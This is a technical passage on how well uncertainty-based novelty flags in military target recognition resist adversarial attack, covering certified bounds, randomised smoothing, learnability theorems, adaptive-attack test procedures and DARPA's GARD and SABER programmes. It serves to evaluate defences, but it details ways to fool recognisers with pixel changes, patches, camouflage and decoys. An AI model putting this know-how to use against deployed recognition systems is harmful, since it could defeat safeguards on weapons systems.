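The AUROC measured under attack is almost the same as the guaranteed AUROC, so a better attack could do little more damage within this budget. On aircraft, the separate network alone guarantees an AUROC of 0.893, but it reaches only 0.928 without an attack. Combining it with the recogniser weakens the guarantee because the bound assumes that an attacked image gets full class confidence, while real familiar images often get lower confidence.

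An operator needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and the guarantees for thresholds are much weaker. Meinke and colleagues found that no current method, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on the share of attacked unfamiliar images that get past a threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) calculated this limit for networks trained on CIFAR-10. It was 100 percent for ProoD, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the threshold catches any attacked images. It was 72 percent for GOOD, averaged over test sets that included pure noise, which is easy to certify.

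### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and takes a majority vote of the network's outputs. For a novelty flag, the output for each copy can be either accept or reject.

If a share $p$ of the copies votes to reject, the majority stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

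$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 90 percent of copies rejected, $R$ is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$.

The proof uses the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies around the original image and around the altered one. In the worst case, all the accepted copies lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the image. The attacker then has to move the image by 1.28 times the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$, to reduce the rejected share to half. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) shows that any smaller change of length $r$ can raise an accepted share $q$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)+r/\sigma)$. A change of length 0.1 could raise the accepted share from 10 to 19 percent.

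A change of length 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each color value by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding more noise can extend the certified radius but also hides detail. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a certified AUROC of 0.982 at a radius of 0.2 for one set of inspection images, but warns that strong noise can cover the defects themselves. Strong noise could likewise hide the shape of a turret when a flag depends on it to tell a new tank from a known one.

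Franco and colleagues applied smoothing to confidence on unfamiliar images. Their system, DISTRO, puts a noise-removing model in front of ProoD's recogniser. They report a guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, but this figure doesn't belong beside those in the tables. It counts any radius above zero, however small. It also gives the lowest possible confidence score to images for which the method could prove nothing, and for an unfamiliar image that counts as a success. Their formula for the highest confidence an attacker can reach,

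$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)+p,$$

where $p$ is now the smoothed confidence, exceeds 1 once $p$ passes about 0.66, so it sets no limit for the most confident images. With interval bounds at 0.01 per pixel, the same system guaranteed 0.595, practically the same as ProoD's 0.596.

Sampling limits the radius too. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and $\sigma=0.12$. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, that many samples can only establish that $p$ is at least about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.38. Covering every change of up to 0.01 per pixel would require a radius of 0.55. A network that needs 5 milliseconds per image would also take 50 seconds to process 10,000 copies.

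### Newer certificates

Much of the research on certificates in 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce this computation. *RRISE* (2026) trains a surrogate to estimate the radius, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes certificates that take less computation and whose guarantees hold on average over images. Clear improvements on ProoD's certified AUROC for unfamiliar objects are hard to find.

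Brau and colleagues favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the most by which the network can stretch a distance. If the uncertainty score has this property, then

$$u(x+\delta)\ge u(x)-L\|\delta\| ,$$

and the certificate costs a single pass. With a score of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and $L=1$, the image stays flagged for every change shorter than 0.3. If all one knows is that each of ten layers can double a distance, $L$ could be 1,024, and the radius shrinks to 0.0003. Developers therefore build the network from layers that can't stretch distances at all, and the difficulty is to keep it accurate.

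*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same constant to detect label attacks. If a small change moves an image across a class boundary, the image can't end up far beyond it, so a narrow margin between the top two classes is a warning sign. This proof doesn't cover an overconfidence attack on an unfamiliar vehicle, because that attack doesn't have to move the image across a boundary.

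### Paint, nets and decoys

All these certificates measure a change by how much the pixel values differ. The patch in the earlier worked example changed 400 pixels by 0.5 each, which is fifty times ProoD's per-pixel budget. The Euclidean length of that change is 10, about thirty times the smoothing radius of 0.32. Even moving the camera slightly can exceed the budget, because pixels along the edge of a dark vehicle on bright sand change from dark to bright. Certified defences against patches exist, but a proof that a patch won't change the label doesn't limit the model's confidence about an unfamiliar object.

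A certificate also covers only one image and the changes within its budget. Suppose a developer certifies a thousand photographs of an unfamiliar launcher. If its crew then covers it with a new net, the camera records an image outside all thousand budgets. The network may well flag that image, but the proofs don't guarantee that it will. A guaranteed AUROC of 0.67 on aircraft is likewise measured on a sample of aircraft, and GOOD's guarantees of 0.981 and 0.033 show how much such figures depend on the sample.

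A decoy has no original image to certify, and a label certificate could only prove that the false label is stable. The images that Kopetzki and colleagues certified as wrong are a related case. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### Tramèr's reduction

Some developers use the flag to catch label attacks on familiar objects, as in the radar tests with added reflectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit for that use. Call a detector robust on a familiar image if it labels the image correctly and, for every change up to $\epsilon$, either rejects the result or still labels it correctly. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects:

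1. Run the detector on the possibly attacked image and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ for an image it accepts, and return that label.

If the attacker moved the original image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search must find an image the detector accepts, because the original is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, and every accepted answer within that distance is correct. The classifier is therefore robust up to $\epsilon/2$. The search is far too slow to run for a deep network, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data is the main limit on robust classifiers.

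This makes the theorem a good check on claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75 percent on CIFAR-10 for changes up to a length of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30 percent at half that length. The dropout and density detector of Feinman and colleagues implied a classifier with 43 percent robust accuracy, compared with 36 percent for the best known. Most of the 14 had not been tested against an attack adapted to them.

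The theorem doesn't apply to an attacked image of an unfamiliar vehicle, because the image has no correct label for the search to recover. A flag could therefore be very robust on such images without implying anything about classifiers. GOOD's results on house numbers are consistent with this. It guaranteed an AUROC of 0.981 with 96.3 percent accuracy, whereas a network with certified labels reached 85.2 percent accuracy at a third of the budget. The proof also doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of their size isn't a distance in the required sense.

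### When a flag can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined a more basic limit, which applies even without an attacker. They asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar images can, given enough of them, learn to flag unfamiliar ones about as well as possible for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in some collection. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the collection includes every possible combination.

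The main obstacle to a guarantee is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images, which a good decoy creates. Suppose a fifth of familiar images are indistinguishable from a fifth of unfamiliar ones, and a share $\alpha$ of all objects is unfamiliar. Accepting the ambiguous images causes errors on $0.2\alpha$ of all objects, and rejecting them causes errors on $0.2(1-\alpha)$. The better choice depends on $\alpha$, which can't be learned from the training images. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) attributes an uncertainty score's failures on lookalike objects to overlap between classes, not to a flaw in the score.

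Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this in a second result, under certain conditions on the learner, and Fang, Li and colleagues extended the theory to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Garov and Chaudhuri dropped those conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) and still found detection impossible in general. However many familiar images a learner has seen, an unfamiliar object might lie in the space between them.

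The positive result assumes that every unfamiliar image is farther than a fixed gap $\Delta$ from every familiar one. A flag that accepts only images within $\Delta$ of a training image therefore never accepts an unfamiliar object. If an attacker can change an image by at most $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the guarantee still holds when the flag accepts only images within $\Delta-\epsilon$ of a training image.

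Photographs of two different vehicles usually differ by much more than 0.01 per pixel, so the gap between them is probably wide enough for small numerical changes. But avoiding flagging familiar vehicles would take too much data. If their images varied in 20 independent ways and each needed five values to cover, the training set would need $5^{20}$ images, or about 95 trillion. Networks need far fewer because they generalise, and the attacks exploit the mistakes they make when they generalise.

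### Why the theorems don't make every flag useless

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to detect unfamiliar objects in every setting, but an army's detector only has to work with its own sensors and vehicle list. They also show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. That is much less certain for a new tank photographed by the same drone as the old ones, because only the content differs. Garov and Chaudhuri think real data may have favourable properties that the worst cases lack.

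A missing certificate doesn't show that an attack can succeed, either. In the two-pixel example, suppose the flag accepts images with a familiarity probability above 0.2. No attack within the budget can raise that probability above 0.15, but the interval bound is 0.25, which is too high to certify the flag.

Even a modest guarantee can make an attack harder. Against an ordinary network, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to completely reverse the ranking of aircraft and animals. Against ProoD, an attacker needs larger changes, which are easier for an analyst to see. How much this helps depends on the attacker's access. The faint pattern that Dutch researchers added to infrared video changed pixels by up to 8/255, three times the limit used to train ProoD. Meinke and colleagues report that some guarantee remains at that size. An attacker who paints the object itself has no such limit, but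 has to contend with distance, light and viewing angle.

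## Testing an uncertainty flag against an adaptive attacker

When no proof covers an attack, the only way to find out whether a novelty flag resists it is to attack the flag. The attacker in the test has to know about the flag and try to defeat it. A sensible order is:

1. State what the attacker knows and may change.
2. Fix the threshold.
3. Attack the uncertainty score itself.
4. Attack unfamiliar objects as well as familiar ones.
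5. Raise the attack budget until the flag breaks.
6. Repeat the test with physical objects.

### Decisions to make before the first attack

The attacker might know the model's weights, architecture and training data, as well as the formula for the uncertainty score and the threshold. They might be allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255, put a two-metre patch on the roof or add three reflectors. It makes sense to start with an attacker who knows everything, because that exposes weaknesses fastest. The tester can then gradually take knowledge away to see how much protection secrecy adds.

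The tester should set the threshold $\tau$ using only familiar images, then check it on a second set of familiar images. If it flags 50 of 1,000 familiar vehicles in that set, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 3.7 and 6.5 percent. The tester should then keep $\tau$ fixed. Lowering it after seeing the attacked scores will catch more attacks, but an operator can't do that before an opponent's first attempt. Ye and colleagues set their radar threshold with examples of the attack under test, though this probably made little difference to their results.

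### Attacking the score until it breaks

The tester should run an overconfidence attack on unfamiliar objects. Familiar objects need both a label attack that keeps the uncertainty score below $\tau$ and an underconfidence attack that raises it above $\tau$. The tester should report the failure rate for each of the three attacks separately, since a flag can do well against one and badly against another.

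An object should count as caught only if the flag catches it under every attack the tester tried. Suppose three attacks each get 20 percent of the unfamiliar objects past the flag. If they succeed on different objects, an opponent who picks the best attack for each object gets 60 percent through, but reporting each attack separately would show that the flag catches 80 percent.

Raising the budget tests the attack as well as the flag. If the budget lets every pixel change all the way from black to white, the attacker can replace a picture of an unknown launcher with a picture of a T-72 that the flag accepts. If the flag still appears to catch the launcher, the attack's search has failed. Another sign of a weak search is a success rate that drops as the budget grows. This happened when Zeng and colleagues ran their one-step attack on images of house numbers.

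### An average that hides a failure

Suppose a test includes 50 unfamiliar objects and the tester attacks 10 of them. The flag catches 36 of the 40 unaltered objects (90 percent) and 1 of the 10 attacked ones (10 percent), for a total of 37 out of 50, or 74 percent. If the contract requires the flag to catch 70 percent of unfamiliar objects, it passes even though it missed nine of the ten attacked objects.

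The total also depends on how many objects the tester chose to attack. If that share is $a$, the flag catches

$$0.9-0.8a$$

of all unfamiliar objects. With two attacked objects instead of ten, the same flag would score 87 percent, and with all 50 attacked it would score 10 percent. In the field the opponent chooses $a$, and will probably disguise the launchers before the trucks. The report therefore has to give the two groups separately.

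Ten attacked objects are also too few to measure the catch rate precisely. One catch in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3 to 45 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of attacked objects get through, the flag would have to catch every object in a test of 59. Even then, the result would apply only to the attack tested, and an opponent may have a stronger one.

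### Errors that make a flag look robust

A weak attack produces the same result as a strong flag. After re-running the failed claims about Bayesian networks, Feng and colleagues made seven recommendations for testing such networks, most of which also apply to other kinds:

1. If the network's predictions are random, attack the loss of the average prediction, not the average of the separate losses.
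2. Make sure that the attack software doesn't apply softmax a second time.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values, but leave dropout and other random parts switched on.
4. Watch the gradients during the attack. When the attack targets accuracy, they should never vanish.
5. Raise the budget to see whether the network breaks. If it does, look for uninformative gradients. If it doesn't, attack an ordinary network with weights from the Bayesian one, or a few fixed samples.
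6. If projected gradient descent fails, try a stronger standard suite such as AutoAttack.
7. Fit the attack to the whole system, for example by targeting both the class and the uncertainty.

Testing the flag with an attack on a single sampled network can easily make it look more robust than it is. Suppose ten sampled networks each give one of two classes a probability of 0.4, and an attack on one network raises its probability to 0.99. If the other nine don't change, the average is 0.46 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, close to the maximum. The flag catches the object only because the attack ignored the other nine networks.

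The first recommendation deals with a subtler version of this. For example, a label attack on two sampled networks with two classes might have a choice of two changes to the image. One gives the true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05 in the two networks, and the other gives it 0.45 in both. The average loss is 1.50 for the first change and 0.80 for the second, so software that maximises the average loss selects the first. But the first change leaves the average probability at 0.52, so the answer stays correct, while the second lowers it to 0.45 and makes the answer wrong. The objection to using the average loss is weaker for an overconfidence attack, which minimises its loss. The average loss can't be lower than the loss calculated from the average probability, so pushing the average loss close to zero also pushes down the other. A tester can try both losses and keep the better result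 for each image.

A double softmax is easy to detect in an overconfidence attack because it stops the loss from approaching zero as it should. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the loss can't fall below 1.46. Feng and colleagues found this error and a second one, averaged gradients, in the code for a 2021 method of certified training. The two errors made a Bayesian network appear to keep 40 percent accuracy on attacked pictures of clothing, when the true figure would have been about 6 percent.

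Vanishing gradients require a different remedy. When Feng and colleagues attacked the dropout detector for cats and dogs, they noticed that the gradients were partly vanishing, so they first attacked the network with dropout switched off. They then used those images as the starting point for 40 more steps that lowered the dropout network's uncertainty. Accuracy fell to 2 percent and the detector failed. A simpler warning sign of gradient problems is that an attack with full access to the weights does no better than random changes of the same size.

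The next table shows how much average selective accuracy can depend on the choice of attack. Half the images were ordinary digits and half were attacked digits. Rejecting images at random gives about 50%. The two-stage attack first changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty.

| Method | One-step label attack | 40-step label attack | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
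| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Parameter-space inference | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Function-space inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |

A buyer who relied on the one-step attack would choose function-space inference, which does worst of the four methods under the two-stage attack. In the dropout row, the plain label attack did slightly more damage than the attack designed to fool the detector, which is a reason to run more than one strong attack.

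### Repeating the test with physical objects

A physical test needs controls. The tester could film an unfamiliar vehicle unpainted, with an ordinary marking, and with a same-sized pattern optimised to lower the uncertainty score. Comparing the last two shows the effect of the optimisation. A test of decoys needs to compare the dummy with the real equipment it imitates.

For each pass of the camera, the tester should record whether the detector missed the vehicle, the flag referred it to a person, or the system accepted a classification. The results should include missed vehicles even though they aren't failures of the flag. Passes are a better unit than frames because a thousand frames of one launcher on one afternoon cover only one launcher in one kind of light.

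### What US test guidance requires

The Department of Defense (DoD) distinguishes developmental testing, which accompanies the design of a system, from operational testing, which puts the system in realistic conditions. Operational testing has binding rules: *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) provides procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both took effect on 9 December 2024.

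Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 offer advice on developmental testing. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for testing calibrated trust, which means roughly that operators rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* lists adversarial testing among its methods, along with runtime assurance, which checks a system's behaviour while it operates.

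Both terms are relevant to a novelty flag, but neither requires an attack on the uncertainty score. A developer could do adversarial testing with a fixed list of old label attacks, and study calibrated trust using only unaltered, unfamiliar objects. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of an advisory report on Air Force testing, likewise separates attacks on AI from the risks of deploying it in an operational environment. A buyer who wants an adaptive attack on the score would do best to specify it in the test plan, along with the attacker's access, the budget and the threshold.

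Rules for testing also don't guarantee that anyone knows how to do it. In March 2025, three months after the manual took effect, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective contractors that operational AI red-teaming, in which a group plays the opponent, did not exist, and that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying or employing AI red teams. Bastian manages SABER, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and was making the case for it, so this description may be somewhat stark.

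### GARD's published tools

DARPA's earlier programme on the subject was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). When announcing it, DARPA (2019) observed that existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme aimed to develop a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic ways to test those defences.

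GARD released several tools for testing. Armory is a virtual testbed for repeatable evaluations, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences, and APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists these tools on its website. DARPA's descriptions of the tools don't mention uncertainty scores, though a tester could presumably adapt the attacks to target them.

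The most unusual release was a set of "test dummies", defences that the researchers know to be broken. They are for practising evaluation, because developers often expect a defence to work against many attacks and then find that a slight variation defeats it (DARPA, 2021). The same idea would be useful for novelty flags. If an attack can't break a flag that is known to be weak, its failure against a new flag is little evidence that the new flag is robust.

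DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that the Pentagon requested no money for it in 2025. Some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. A DARPA official said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise patterns and physical attacks, but the article gives no test results for military recognisers.

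### SABER's exercises and their undisclosed results

SABER aims to build a model red team for AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER* page. The solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that laboratory results may be misleading because researchers usually have the target model's weights and perfect control over its input. In SABER's exercises, the red team gets no weights or passwords in advance, though it may try to steal them. A patch must also work despite changes in viewing angle, weather and glare.

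The plan has two exercises of nine months each, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle in the first exercise and to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions in the second. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and will examine how easily the defenders notice an attack. This fits the first step of the procedure above well.

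SABER's measure of success fits a novelty flag less well. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, $P$ is 0.5. With $T$ and $C$ both at 0.4 and equal weights, $R$ is 2.31. Cutting the cost to 0.2 raises $R$ to 2.73, an 18 percent improvement, although the attack does no more harm than before. The target for the third experiment is 20 percent above the baseline.

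The ground exercise may even reward attacks that make the vehicle less confident. Bastian's diagram of the vehicle includes uncertainty estimation next to route planning. If the vehicle's estimated uncertainty about the terrain rises, it will probably slow down, which counts in the red team's favour, whereas an overconfident vehicle keeps its speed until it collides with something. The drone exercise is closer to target recognition, since a drone that strikes a decoy with high confidence has presumably failed its mission. But a failure rate alone wouldn't show whether the detector, the recogniser or the flag was at fault.

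DARPA planned to start in early November 2025, with about four months of preparation before the first exercise. On that schedule the ground tests would finish around December 2026, but they may be running late. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Kitware is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

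No results from SABER appear to be public, and many may never be, because the programme is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. The red team will share feedback with the developers of the systems it attacks, but improving those systems is outside the programme's scope. Other military work is also only partly public. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) answered a Pentagon inquiry about defeating target recognition. Its public summary mentions retroreflectors, masking and specially designed images but gives no success rates. A military novelty flag could therefore have passed or failed a test like the one described here without anyone outside the programme knowing.
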